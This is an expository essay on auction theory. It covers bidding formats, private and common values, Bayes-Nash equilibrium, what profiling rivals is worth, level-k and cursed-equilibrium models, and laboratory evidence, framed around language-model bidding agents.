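# Profiling rival bidders in repeated auctions: what economic models predict for language-model agents

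## Auction formats, private values and beliefs about rivals

In many auction markets, the same bidders meet repeatedly. Builders tender against the same few competitors for public contracts, and advertisers bid against each other for space beside search results. A bidder can use its rivals' past bids to build a profile of each one, which estimates what the rival wants, how much money it has left and how it tends to bid. *HARBOR* (Jiang, Xiong and Liu, 2025) simulates a housing auction among agents built on large language models, in which one agent profiles its competitors as the sale proceeds.

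Whether a bidder gains from profiling its rivals depends heavily on the rules of the auction. The economist William Vickrey explained why for a single sale in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), and the study of repeated auctions still starts from his results.

### The formats

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Governments award contracts and mining leases this way, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper to that year's economics prize. A second-price sealed-bid auction is the same, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. Most stamp auctions by mail work this way, according to Klemperer's *A Survey of Auction Theory* (2004). In an English auction,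 the bidding is open and the price rises. Theorists usually use a simplified version in which the price rises continuously, bidders drop out publicly and cannot return, and the last remaining bidder pays the price at which the last rival quit.

Suppose a museum, a hotel and a collector want the same antique clock. It is worth $90,000 to the museum, $72,000 to the hotel and $30,000 to the collector. Each bidder knows only its own value and thinks each rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100,000.

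| Format | Museum | Hotel | Collector | Price | Museum's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | bids 60 | bids 48 | bids 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Second-price | bids 90 | bids 72 | bids 30 | 72 | 18 |
| English | stays in | drops out at 72 | drops out at 30 | 72 | 18 |

The museum wins in all three formats. In the first-price auction, it would make no profit by bidding its full value of 90, so it bids less to keep a profit if it wins, and the other bidders do the same. Economists call this shading. The bidders here shade to two-thirds of their values, which is the equilibrium for three bidders. In the other two formats, the hotel's value sets the price, and nobody gains by shading.

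The museum does better under first-price rules here only because the hotel happened to value the clock highly. The average price over all the values the three bidders might have had is 50 in every format. This is a case of the revenue equivalence theorem, which Vickrey first proved for values spread evenly over a range.

### Where values come from

The clock has a private value, meaning what it is worth to one bidder alone. The museum would still value it at 90 after learning how much the hotel liked it. An oil lease has a common value, meaning that the oil is worth much the same to every company but none of them knows how much. Each company estimates that value from its own geological tests and would revise its estimate on seeing a competitor's. The winner tends to be the company with the most optimistic test, and a company that ignores this can pay more than the lease is worth, a mistake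 called the winner's curse.

Most real items combine private and common values. Klemperer's example is a painting, which a buyer values mainly for pleasure but also for its resale price, which depends on other people's taste. With private values, a profile only helps a bidder predict rivals' bids, but with common values it can also help the bidder work out what those rivals know about the item.

Models of repeated auctions also differ in whether a bidder's value carries over from one round to the next. *Should First-Price Auctions Be Transparent?* (Bergemann and Hörner, 2018) studies bidders whose private values persist. In *Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions* (2020), the bidder sees a new good and receives a new value every round. According to *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024), studies of bidding algorithms in repeated auctions have reached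 qualitatively different results because they differ in whether values persist and in the type of learning algorithm.

How much a rival's past bid reveals about its next one depends on whether its value persists between auctions. Suppose a hotel always bids two-thirds of its value, and last month it bid 48 for a clock. If its value persists, it still values such a clock at 72 and will bid 48 for the next one. If it gets a fresh value each month, last month's bid is no guide to this month's value, and only a long run of bids will show the range the hotel's bids fall in. Klemperer describes an intermediate case from a 1968 thesis by Armando Ortega Reichert, in which a bidder's values in two successive first-price auctions are correlated, so the first bid gives partial evidence about the second value. Tastes plausibly work like this, since a family that wants a big garden will want one at the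 next house as well, even though the houses differ.

### The first-price bidder's problem

A bidder with value v who bids b gains v − b if it wins and nothing if it loses. So it chooses b to maximise

(v − b) × P(b wins).

Raising the bid b increases the bidder's chance of winning but reduces its payoff if it wins. Its best response is the bid that maximizes its expected payoff, given its beliefs about rivals' bids.

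Suppose two bidders each have a private value equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and one of them bids half its value. If the other has value v and bids b, it wins when its rival's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b (for b up to ½, the most the rival ever bids). Its expected profit is therefore 2b(v − b). The slope of this profit with respect to b is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2, so its best response is also to bid half its value. When both bidders do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. It is called a Bayes-Nash equilibrium because each bidder knows its own value but only the odds of the other's.

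On the 0-to-100 scale, a bidder with a value of 80 should bid 40. It wins 80% of the time and makes 40 when it does, for an average profit of 32. A bid of 30 wins 60% of the time at a profit of 50, and a bid of 50 always wins at a profit of 30. Both average 30, so bidding 10 too low or too high reduces the average profit by only 2.

With n bidders, the same steps give a bid of (n − 1)v/n, as Vincent Knight's textbook chapter *Auctions* derives in full. Bidders shade less as competition increases, bidding two-thirds of their value when there are three bidders and nine-tenths when there are ten.

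Nothing in the bidder's problem refers to rivals except P(b wins). Write G(b) for the probability that the highest rival bid falls below b, and g(b) for its rate of increase at b. The best bid then satisfies

b = v − G(b)/g(b),

so the right amount of shading depends on rivals through G and through nothing else. Vickrey made the point in 1961: the probability distribution of the others' bids is "all that concerns him directly". Consider a rival whose value lies anywhere from 0 to 100 and who bids half of it, and another whose value lies anywhere from 0 to 50 and who bids all of it. They have different means and different habits. But both produce bids spread evenly from 0 to 50, and the best response to either is the same. A profile pays in a first-price auction only if it improves the bidder's estimate of G.

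This result covers a single sale with private values. In a common-value auction, rivals' bids also give information about v itself, and in a repeated auction, a bid in one sale may change how rivals act in later ones.

### Why second-price bidders can ignore each other

In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays. The museum's value is 90, so it wants to win when the highest rival bid is below 90 and lose when that bid is above 90, and it can ensure both by bidding exactly 90.

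Any other bid can only lower the museum's profit. If the museum bids 70, the outcome changes only when h lies between 70 and 90. In the clock example h is 72, so the museum would lose an item it could have won at a profit of 18. If it bids 100, the outcome changes only when h lies between 90 and 100, and then it wins at a loss, which is 5 when h is 95. This holds however the rivals chose their bids, even if they bid at random. Bidding one's value is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the rivals do.

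Even a profile that predicted every rival bid exactly would not help a bidder in a second-price auction with private values. Vickrey counted this among the format's chief merits. First-price bidders have to estimate what others think the item is worth and what strategy they will follow, whereas the second-price rule makes such appraisals "entirely superfluous". The same reasoning applies to an English auction with private values, where a bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches their value and then leave.

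Vickrey's result assumes that bidders do not collude, and it covers only a single sale. His paper shows that it can fail when items are sold in sequence. Suppose two identical items are sold one after the other, the first by second-price rules, and each of n bidders wants only one. A bidder who loses the first sale can still win the second, so the equilibrium bid in the first falls to (n − 2)v/(n − 1), where v is the bidder's value. With three bidders, that is half of v. When bidders look ahead to a later sale, their beliefs about rivals matter again, even in the second-price format.

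### Beliefs about beliefs

To estimate G, a bidder has to reason about what other bidders are thinking. Psychologists call this capacity theory of mind, a term from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states such as purposes and beliefs to others and uses them to predict behaviour. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, sort such thoughts by depth. "Jessica knows there is a newspaper on the table" is a first-order thought, and "Jack believes that Jessica knows it" is second-order. For a bidder, first-order theory of mind means modelling what a rival wants and believes, such as that the hotel is keen on this clock and expects little competition. Second-order means modelling what the rival believes about the bidder, such as that the hotel thinks the museum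 always shades by a third.

The chain has no natural end. If the hotel's bid depends on what it expects of the museum, the museum must ask what the hotel expects, and what the hotel thinks the museum expects. Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four such steps are enough to make people uncomfortable. Economic theory usually deals with the regress by assuming all of it at once. Common knowledge of rationality means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit, where "rational" means choosing whatever has the highest expected payoff given one's beliefs. (Level-k models cut the chain off after a few steps instead.)

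Common knowledge requires people to know that others know a fact, as well as knowing it themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a class in which every student has privately heard that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows, but once a student says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows.

Even common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee that bidders reach an equilibrium, because it rules out only choices that no sensible belief could justify. An equilibrium also requires bidders' beliefs to match what the others actually do. In the game of chicken, two drivers speeding towards each other may both rationally hold their course because each is wrongly confident that the other will swerve.

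Auction theorists partly address this with a second assumption, the common prior: before learning their own values, all bidders agree on how likely each value is. Vickrey pictured a parlour game where each player draws a card from a personal deck. Everyone knows what is in every deck, but no one sees another player's card. The decks may differ, so one bidder can be known to be richer or keener than the rest. The v/2 formula depends on this assumption because each bidder must know that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the other believes the same about them.

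Vickrey also mentioned a less demanding way for bidders to learn how their rivals bid, which is to watch them over many rounds. Profiling does this, and the idea slightly predates Vickrey's equilibrium analysis of auctions. Klemperer notes that in 1956 Lawrence Friedman, writing in the operations research literature, modelled bidders who estimate opponents' strategies from past behaviour, though Klemperer calls Friedman's model of that behaviour naive.

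### What a profile can contain

In the auction that Jiang and colleagues built, a profile is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each type of buyer the rival might be, such as a first-time homebuyer or someone downsizing. Every number starts at zero. The profiling agent raises the numbers for the types who would like a particular house if the rival bids hard for it, and lowers them if the rival does not. The agent receives separate records of what each rival has won and how it bid on each house. The profile itself describes the rival's tastes, and therefore how it values the houses on sale.

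Knowing a rival's value exactly does not reveal its strategy, the rule that turns its value into a bid. Vickrey analysed a first-price auction in which everyone knows one bidder's value. If that value is 80 and the other bidder's can be anything from 0 to 100, the first bidder has to randomise in equilibrium, with bids ranging from 40 to 64. If it always made the same bid, the second bidder would bid slightly more whenever that was profitable.

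A rival's budget limits what it can bid, however much it values the item, and shrinks with every purchase. In a public sale, competitors who know the rival's starting budget can work out how much is left.

The same bid can result from different values, bidding strategies or budgets. Suppose a rival bids 40 in a two-bidder first-price auction. It may value the item at 80 and bid half its value, value it at 40 and bid its full value, or value it at 100 and want to bid 50 but have only 40 left. Now suppose a third bidder joins for the next, identical item. A rival that values it at 80 and follows the equilibrium formula would raise its bid to about 53, while one that bids its full value of 40 would stay at 40. The budget-limited rival would also stay at 40 until its budget was topped up, and would then bid 67.

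## What knowing a rival's bidding style is worth in one auction

A bidder's profile of a rival is worth the extra profit the bidder can expect from making the best response to the profile instead of bidding as it would against a stranger. In the simplest case, the rival does not know that anyone is profiling it and so bids as it always does. An accurate profile then cannot lower the bidder's expected profit, because the bidder can ignore it.

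Knowing a rival's bidding style is worth nothing in a second-price or English auction for a single item, with private values and no budget limits, because a bidder's best plan does not depend on its rivals. Fang and Morris (2006), in *Multidimensional private value auctions*, conclude that second-price bidders have no reason to pay for information about a rival's private value. This conclusion does not extend to items whose value is partly common to all bidders. Kim and Koh (2017), in *Learning Rival's Information in Interdependent Value Auctions*, model bidders who can learn what a rival knows about such an item. Bidders do this more often under first-price rules but earn more under second-price rules.

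### A rival who always bids the same fraction of its value

In a first-price auction, the answer depends on how the rival bids. Suppose there are n bidders with private values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every rival bids a fixed fraction a of its value. That fraction is the rivals' bidding style. Each rival's bids are then spread evenly from 0 to 100a, so a bid of b beats one rival with probability b/100a, and beats all n − 1 of them with probability (b/100a)^(n − 1). A bidder with value v therefore chooses b to maximise

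(v − b) × (b/100a)^(n − 1).

The fraction a only scales this expression, so it changes how much the bidder earns but not which bid earns the most, which is (n − 1)v/n unless that exceeds 100a. No rival bids more than 100a, so bidding above it would only waste money. The best response is therefore the smaller of (n − 1)v/n and 100a.

A bidder with no profile would bid (n − 1)v/n anyway, since that is the equilibrium bid. Knowing *a* helps only if *a* is below (n − 1)/n, because only then can the equilibrium bid exceed the ceiling of 100*a*. With two bidders, it helps only if the rival bids less than half its value.

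With two bidders and a = 0.3, the rival never bids above 30. Without the profile, the bidder bids v/2. When v is below 60, it wins with probability v/60 and earns v²/120 on average. When v is above 60, it always wins and earns v/2. Its expected profit over all values of v is 22. With the profile, the bidder still bids v/2 but never more than 30. This changes its bid only when v is above 60, which happens 40% of the time, and saves it 10 on average in those cases. The profile therefore raises expected profit by 4, to 26.

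For any a below one half, the same steps give a gain of 25(1 − 2a)². The table compares this gain with the profit of a bidder who also knows the rival's value in each auction and so can predict its exact bid.

| Rival bids this fraction of its value | Profit with no profile | Profit knowing the fraction | Profit knowing the fraction and the rival's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23.7 | 32.7 | 40.7 |
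| 0.3 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.4 | 19.7 | 20.7 | 32.7 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 29.2 |
| 0.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 20.7 |

The gain from knowing a rival's style shrinks quickly as the rival approaches equilibrium. The profile is worth nothing against a rival who bids 0.8 of its value. That rival bids far too much, but the bidder cannot exploit this because its best bid is still v/2, and it wins less often than it would against an equilibrium rival. Against a timid rival, much of the benefit comes without profiling. A bidder who keeps bidding v/2 makes 22 when a = 0.3, compared with 16.7 against an equilibrium rival.

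With more bidders, a profile is useful even when rivals shade their bids less. If two rivals both bid half their values, knowing this raises a third bidder's profit from 12.0 to 14.1. If only one rival bids half and the other bids the equilibrium two-thirds, the gain falls to 0.6.

### Knowing the rival's value

Knowing the rival's value in a particular auction is worth much more. Suppose the rival bids half its value, and the bidder knows both this habit and the rival's value. The bidder can then bid a penny more than the rival whenever its own value is higher than the rival's bid. If the rival bids r, the bidder's average profit is (100 − r)²/200, which is 50 when r is 0 and 12.5 when r is 50. The average over all rival bids from 0 to 50 is 29.2, compared with 16.7 for a bidder who knows neither the habit nor the value.

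Two-thirds of this gain of 12.5 comes from paying less for items the bidder would have won anyway. The rest comes from winning 75% of the time instead of 50%. In some of these extra wins, the rival values the item more but has shaded its bid too far below that value to win.

The bidder needs to know the rival's style and have an estimate of the rival's value to predict the rival's bid. In the uniform example, knowing the style alone is often worth nothing.

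### What depends on evenly spread values

The best bid does not depend on the fraction a because values are spread evenly from zero. This also holds whenever the chance that a rival's value is below x is proportional to some power of x, but not in general.

Suppose instead that two bidders' values are spread evenly from 50 to 100, so the equilibrium bid is 25 + v/2. If the rival bids 0.8 of its value, its bids run from 40 to 80, and the best response is 20 + v/2. A bidder who knows the rival's style bids 5 less at every value, which raises its expected profit from 8.3 to 9.0. So a profile can raise profit even against a rival who bids well over half its value. The rule that only heavy shading matters, and all the amounts in the table, apply only to the earlier case.

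Three other conclusions hold for any distribution of private values. In a second-price auction, a profile is worth nothing. In a first-price auction, an accurate profile never hurts the bidder who has it if the rival doesn't know about it, and predicting the rival's exact bid is worth at least as much as knowing only its style.

### Flat payoffs near the best bid

The gain of 0.7 in the last example is small because expected profit changes slowly near the best bid. Against a rival who bids half its value, bidding x too high or too low lowers expected profit by x²/50 (for bids up to 50). An error of 5 costs 0.5, and an error of 20 costs 8. A profile therefore adds very little when the bid is already close to the best one.

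Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, used this flatness to criticise laboratory research on bidding. Experimenters had compared actual bids with predicted ones and repeatedly found that people bid more than the equilibrium for risk-neutral bidders, who care only about average profit. Harrison argued that it was more natural to measure how much expected profit people lost by bidding differently from the prediction, and concluded that the evidence was too weak to reject the simple equilibrium models.

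Merlo and Schotter (1992) and Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) were among the economists who published replies under the same title. Cox and colleagues, whose experiments Harrison had criticised, objected that the calculations used median losses. A median bid seldom wins a first-price auction, so changing it makes little difference to expected earnings, however foolish the bid is. They cited another critic, Daniel Friedman, who pointed out that by this measure even four or more people bidding at random between zero and their values would seem to be doing almost nothing wrong. The subjects' total losses were not trivial. In one series of experiments they earned $22.48 on average, when risk-neutral bidding would have earned $48.42. If the $48.42 is based on everyone bidding less, though, a bidder who changed alone would have recovered only part of the difference.

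The better evidence comes from raising the stakes, which should lower bids if people overbid because mistakes cost them little. Cox and colleagues tripled the payoffs, and later experiments by Smith and Walker multiplied them by as much as 20. Bids stayed above the risk-neutral level and, if anything, rose slightly. So the low cost of mistakes does not explain why people overbid, although by Harrison's arithmetic, bidders can still gain only a little by correcting small errors.

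Flatness makes a good profile less valuable, but it also helps profiling by giving rivals little reason to abandon their habits. Against an opponent who bids half its value, a rival who bids 0.3 of its own value makes 14.0 instead of the 16.7 it would make by also bidding half, so it may take a long time to notice anything wrong. Cox and colleagues found that the ratio of bid to value differed significantly between people, and that 80% of subjects bid in a stable way when retested for money.

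Flatness also limits the damage from a mistaken profile. If a bidder believes that its rival bids 0.3 of its value when the rival actually bids 0.5, the bidder will cap its own bids at 30 and lose 1.1 on average. If the belief were right, it would gain 4.

*Identifying the Source of Misbehavior in First-Price Auctions with Bounds on Overbidding* (Rezende, 2006) separates three reasons why people might overbid: they may misjudge the item's value, mispredict their opponents, or fail to work out the best response. Even a correct profile of rivals helps only with the second.

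### When the rival knows that it is known

The analysis so far assumes that the rival bids as if its value were private, but a rival who knows that its value is exposed will bid differently. Vickrey's example of a bidder who randomises its bids because everyone knows its value can be used to measure the difference. Averaging over both bidders' possible values gives these expected profits.

| Who knows the other's value | Profiler's profit | Rival's profit |
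|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Profiler, secretly | 29.2 | 8.3 |
| Profiler, and the rival is aware of it | 20.1 | 8.3 |
| Both, openly | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Once the rival knows it is being profiled, the profiler's gain falls from 12.5 to 3.4, but the rival earns no more than before. If its value is 80, for instance, it expects to make 16 whether it naively bids 40 or randomises.

When both bidders know both values, the gain disappears. The bidder with the higher value bids just enough to beat the other's value, which gives the same result as a second-price auction. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *Information in the first price auction*, point out that profits are therefore the same under full information as under none, but that they can differ under partial information.

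Kim and Che, in *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions* (2004), studied bidders who know some rivals' values but not others'. Established firms, for example, may know each other better than they know a newcomer. In the model, each bidder knows the values of everyone in their own group, but only how likely different values are for bidders outside it.

With four bidders in two pairs and values spread evenly, the member of each pair with the higher value bids, in equilibrium, two-thirds of that value or its partner's value, whichever is higher. With no information about anyone, it would bid three-quarters of its value. It can ignore a partner whose value is below two-thirds of its own and bid as if it faced only the two outsiders, but it has to bid at least the value of a stronger partner.

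When bidders know some rivals' values but not others', the item can go to someone other than the bidder who values it most. Suppose there are two pairs of bidders, and each bidder knows its partner's value but not the values in the other pair. One pair has values of 80 and 40, and the other has values of 70 and 60. The bidder with a value of 80 bids only 53 because its partner's value is low. The bidder with a value of 70 has to bid 60 to beat its partner, so it wins. Kim and Che show that such misallocations reduce the seller's revenue in first-price auctions, while second-price auctions are unaffected. Bidders gain only slightly from knowing their partners' values. In this example, each one's average profit rises from 5.0 to 5.2.

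### Noisy signals about rivals

In practice, a bidder's profile of a rival is uncertain, and the rival usually cannot see it. Fang and Morris model both features. Two bidders each have a high or low value, and each privately receives a signal of the other's value that is correct with probability q. A high-value bidder bids more after a "high" signal than after a "low" one.

Both bidders gain from this arrangement if the signals are informative but imperfect. Suppose each bidder's value is either 0 or 100, and 100 is three times as likely. Each bidder's expected profit is 18.75 if the signals are useless, rises to 26.1 if they are right 80% of the time, and returns to 18.75 if they are always right. Each bidder sometimes bids low because its signal suggests a weak rival. With imperfect signals, this happens even when both bidders are strong, which reduces the competition between them.

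If one bidder profiles better than the other, so that their signals differ in accuracy, the first-price auction in this model generally has no equilibrium, which makes the outcome hard to predict.

Profits can move the other way when bidders can see who is informed. In one example, values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each bidder can buy a signal that shows whether the other's value is above or below 50, and each sees whether the other has bought one. Fang and Morris calculate that each bidder's expected profit, before the cost of the signal, is 16.7 if neither buys and 13.3 if both do. If only one buys, the buyer makes 17.9 and the other makes 12.1. If the signal costs less than about 1.2, each bidder does better by buying it, regardless of what the other does, so both buy and end up worse off than if neither had.

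The exact figures need caution because the calculation gives an uninformed bidder whose value is below 50 only half the profit that the paper's bidding formulas imply. Recalculating the unequal match-ups gives roughly 17 for the buyer and 12 for the rival when only one buys the information, and 12.5 each when both do, so the bidders still face the same dilemma.

### The limits on what information can do

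In *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017) studied how much bidders' information can change the outcome of a first-price auction. They fixed the distribution of values and considered every possible arrangement of who knows what. Even under the arrangement that is worst for the seller, winning bids do not fall below a minimum level, because if they did, some bidder would gain by bidding more.

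When bidders know their own private values, a sensible rival never bids more than its value, so a bidder can always earn at least what it would make against rivals who bid their full values. With two bidders and evenly spread values, that minimum is 8.3, half the usual profit. The exposed rival in the table of secret and open knowledge earned exactly this amount, so in this setting no arrangement of information can leave a bidder worse off than having its value exposed.

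In their 2015 draft, Bergemann and colleagues show that all the bidders can be held to their minimum profit at the same time, even though the item goes to whoever values it most. With two bidders, the seller's average revenue is then 50 instead of 33.3, partly because the bidders have only vague information about each other. Suppose a bidder with a value of 90 learns only that its rival's value is below 18 and that the rival will bid its full value. The best bid is 18, since a slightly higher chance of winning is worth more than a slightly lower price. If the bidder knew the rival's exact value, it would pay 9 on average.

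Other arrangements raise the bidders' profits by leaving them unsure whether a low bid will win. With private values, Bergemann and colleagues give an exact formula for the seller's minimum revenue only when each value is either high or low. They also consider the most extreme arrangements unlikely in practice. The bounds show that better information about rivals need not help bidders as a group and, with two bidders, can reduce their profit by up to half.

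### An experiment with known rivals

Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, tested Kim and Che's predictions on 80 economics undergraduates. Over 30 rounds, half bid in first-price auctions and half in second-price auctions. In each round, the experimenters put the students into random groups of four and gave each student a value between 0 and 100 tokens, worth 8 cents apiece. Each group then bid three times with the same values. Students knew only their own value the first time, also knew one rival's the second time, and knew everyone's the third time. They learned the results only after all three auctions, so they could not infer anything from the earlier bids in that round.

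In the first-price auctions, the students used the information much as theory predicts. With no information, the students who had the higher value in their pair bid about 0.79 of it, compared with 0.75 in equilibrium. After learning their partner's value, they bid 0.70 of their own when the partner was weak, compared with 0.67 in equilibrium. When the partner was strong, their bids rose almost one for one with the partner's value. Individual students were less consistent. Among those whose first bid had been no higher than the partner's value, 54% raised it to match that value, but 33% still bid too little to be sure of beating the partner.

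Across all the students, bids made with no information averaged 0.80 of value. With four bidders and evenly spread values, knowing a rival's bidding style helps only if the rival bids less than 0.75 of value. A rival who discovered that these students overbid would therefore have had no reason to change its own bid.

Knowing rivals' values did affect profits. Subtracting the price from the winner's value gives the winner's average profit per auction, in tokens.

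| | No rival's value known | One known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, predicted | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.7 |
| First-price, actual | 11.6 | 14.6 | 16.1 |
| Second-price, predicted | 21.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Second-price, actual | 20.1 | 16.5 | 13.5 |

In the first-price auctions, profit rose by 4.5 tokens from the first column to the last, far more than predicted. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the overbidding to risk aversion: people bid higher to avoid losing, especially when they know little about their rivals. On that account, the information helped the students mostly by giving them the confidence to stop overbidding. But the auctions always ran from least to most information, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the same values a second and third time.

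In the second-price auctions, where the information should have made no difference, profit fell by a third. The share of students who bid their true value dropped from 77% to 66% and then to 58%. Much of the change came from students who had just learned that their partner had a higher value. The share of them who bid more than their own value rose from 14% to 32% after they learned this. They could not expect to win, but they could raise the price the winner paid.

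Andreoni and colleagues attribute the overbidding to spite. Mistakes do not explain it well, because it continued in the last ten rounds while underbidding became much rarer. When they asked the 40 second-price bidders afterwards, 24 said they had sometimes bid above their value, and half of those volunteered that they had wanted to reduce the winner's earnings. Knowing the winner's value let them do this with little risk of winning at a loss. Of the overbids by students with the second-highest value, 19% were exactly one token below the value of the student they expected to win.

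## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models of how bidders reason

In equilibrium, every bidder correctly predicts how the others turn their values into bids. Bidders who have met in many similar auctions may learn to do this, but newcomers have little evidence to learn from. Level-k models describe people who reason about their rivals for a step or two and then stop. These models appeal to profilers because they provide a short list of types a rival might be, each with its own bidding rule.

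### Building the levels

*Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) gives the standard version for auctions. It starts from a level-0 bidder, who does not think strategically. A level-1 bidder assumes that all its rivals are level 0 and best-responds to them, a level-2 bidder assumes that they are all level 1, and so on. From level 1 upwards, bidders understand the rules and calculate correctly, and their only mistake is an oversimplified view of their rivals. The model does not assume common knowledge of rationality, yet it usually predicts a single bid for each value. In a first-price auction, common knowledge of rationality alone would allow a range of bids.

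The predictions depend heavily on what level 0 does, and Crawford and Iriberri consider two possibilities. A random level-0 bidder is equally likely to make any bid in the feasible range, whatever it knows about the item. A truthful level-0 bidder bids what its own information suggests the item is worth. A "random level-1" bidder expects random level-0 rivals but does not bid randomly itself. Level 0 is mostly an assumption in the other types' reasoning, and in Crawford and Iriberri's main estimates, at most 4% of real bidders belonged to it.

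### Private values

In a second-price auction with private values, every bidder from level 1 upwards bids its value, because that is a dominant strategy. Levels 1 and above also bid alike in a first-price auction with evenly spread values. If values run from 0 to 100, both kinds of level-0 bidder produce bids spread evenly from 0 to 100. The best response for a bidder with value v facing n − 1 such rivals is to bid (n − 1)v/n, which is the equilibrium bid. A level-2 bidder expects its rivals to bid this way, so it does the same, as does every higher level. Most laboratory experiments with first-price auctions have used evenly spread values, so their results cannot show whether people reason in levels.

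Unevenly spaced values can make the types bid differently, though often only slightly. In one experiment by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, two bidders each had a value of 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 12 and could bid only whole numbers. The equilibrium bids are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively. In their *Supplement to "Level-k Auctions"* (2007), Crawford and Iriberri calculate that a random level-1 bidder departs from equilibrium only when its value is 12. It thinks the rival is equally likely to bid any whole number from 0 to 12, so it bids 6, for an expected profit of 3.00, rather than 5, for 2.96. A level-2 bidder with a value of 12 expects a level-1 rival, who never bids 5. It bids 4, because raising its bid to 5 would only turn ties at 4 into wins, which isn't worth paying more for.

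### Common values and the winner's curse

The types differ much more when the item has a common value. Suppose four companies bid for an oil lease that is worth the same to all of them. Each company's estimate can be up to $12 million too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely. Kagel and Levin used this structure in their experiments. The table applies Crawford and Iriberri's formulas to a company whose estimate is $100 million. The first-price figures leave out a small correction that matters only for very low estimates.

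| Type | Second-price bid ($ million) | First-price bid ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 94 | 88 |
| Random level 1 | 100 | 94 |
| Random level 2 | 92 | 88 |
| Truthful level 1 | 92 | 88 |
| Truthful level 2 | 106.5 | 88 |

A company's bid matters only if it wins, so the company should estimate the lease's value assuming it barely won. In equilibrium, all four companies shade their bids in the same way, so a company that barely wins has an estimate equal to its strongest rival's and higher than those of the other two. If its estimate is 100, it should expect the lease to be worth only 94, and in a second-price auction it bids 94.

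A random level-1 bidder makes no such correction. It believes that its rivals bid at random, regardless of their estimates, so it thinks it would learn nothing about the oil by outbidding them. It therefore bids its full estimate of 100. If all four companies do this, the second-highest estimate sets the price, which is above the true value on average. The winner loses an average of $2.4 million, compared with a profit of $3.6 million in equilibrium. Under first-price rules, level-1 bidders bid below their estimates to try to make a profit, but not far enough below, and the winner loses an average of $1.2 million instead of making $4.8 million.

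A random level-2 bidder does learn from winning, because it expects its level-1 rivals to bid their full estimates. A bid of 92 would therefore win only if all of their estimates were below 92. If the highest rival estimate is 92 and its own is 100, the lease is worth 92 on average, so 92 is the most it should bid. This is more cautious than equilibrium, because beating rivals who overbid implies a lower value than beating rivals who shade their bids. A truthful level-2 bidder expects its rivals to be this cautious, so it treats winning as a weaker sign of low value and bids more than its own estimate.

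Level-1 bidders can bid below equilibrium as well as above it. In an experiment by Avery and Kagel, two bidders competed under second-price rules for an item worth the sum of their private numbers, each between 1 and 4. The equilibrium bid is twice one's own number. A random level-1 bidder instead adds its rival's average number, 2.5, to its own, so it bids 4 instead of 3 when its number is 1.5, and 6 instead of 7 when its number is 3.5. A level-2 bidder expects that if it wins, it will pay its rival's number plus 2.5 for an item worth its rival's number plus its own. It therefore expects to profit from any win if its number is above 2.5 and to lose money on any win if its number is below 2.5, so it bids high enough to beat every level-1 bid in the first case and too low to beat any in the second.

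### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005) proposed cursed equilibrium as another explanation of the winner's curse. Their bidders correctly predict how often rivals will make each bid, but underestimate how closely those bids reflect what the rivals know. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the mistake. A bidder with a χ of 0 behaves as in equilibrium, while a fully cursed bidder, with a χ of 1, sees no connection between rivals' bids and their information. In the second-price oil auction, a company with an estimate of 100 bids 94 + 6χ.

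A fully cursed bidder makes the same second-price bid as a random level-1 bidder, since both ignore what winning reveals about the item's value. The two theories can make different predictions when values are private. Winning then reveals nothing about the item's value, so cursed equilibrium is the same as ordinary equilibrium and cannot explain why people overbid. A level-1 bidder has mistaken beliefs about rivals' bids, which can still affect how it bids in any first-price auction.

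### Which bidders the model fits

Crawford and Iriberri compared the theories on four sets of experimental data. They used only the first five rounds played by inexperienced people, because later bids may reflect learning instead of reasoning. They assigned each person to the type that best fitted their bids, allowing some people to be more erratic than others. The table gives the percentage of people assigned to each type. Where two types bid alike, one row covers both.

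| Type | Kagel–Levin, first-price | Kagel–Levin, second-price | Avery–Kagel, second-price | Goeree–Holt–Palfrey, first-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random level 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random level 1 | 59 | 21 | 65 | 65 |
| Random level 2 | 4 | 21 | 9 | 4 |
| Truthful level 1 | 18 | same as random level 2 | same as random level 2 | 14 |
| Truthful level 2 | same as equilibrium | 32 | 22 | 1 |
| Equilibrium | 16 | 25 | 4 | 16 |

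In three of the four data sets, around 60% of people bid like random level-1 bidders. The level-k model fitted better than cursed equilibrium in both second-price common-value experiments, and slightly worse in the first-price one. In the private-value experiment, it fitted better than quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make random mistakes, but make costlier ones less often, and take other people's mistakes into account.

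The estimated shares depend heavily on what is assumed about bidders' errors. When Crawford and Iriberri instead assumed that everyone of a given type was equally erratic, the share of random level-1 bidders fell from 59% to 35% in the first data set and rose from 65% to 98% in the last. Their statistical tests rejected that assumption, but a profiler with only a few bids would need a similar one.

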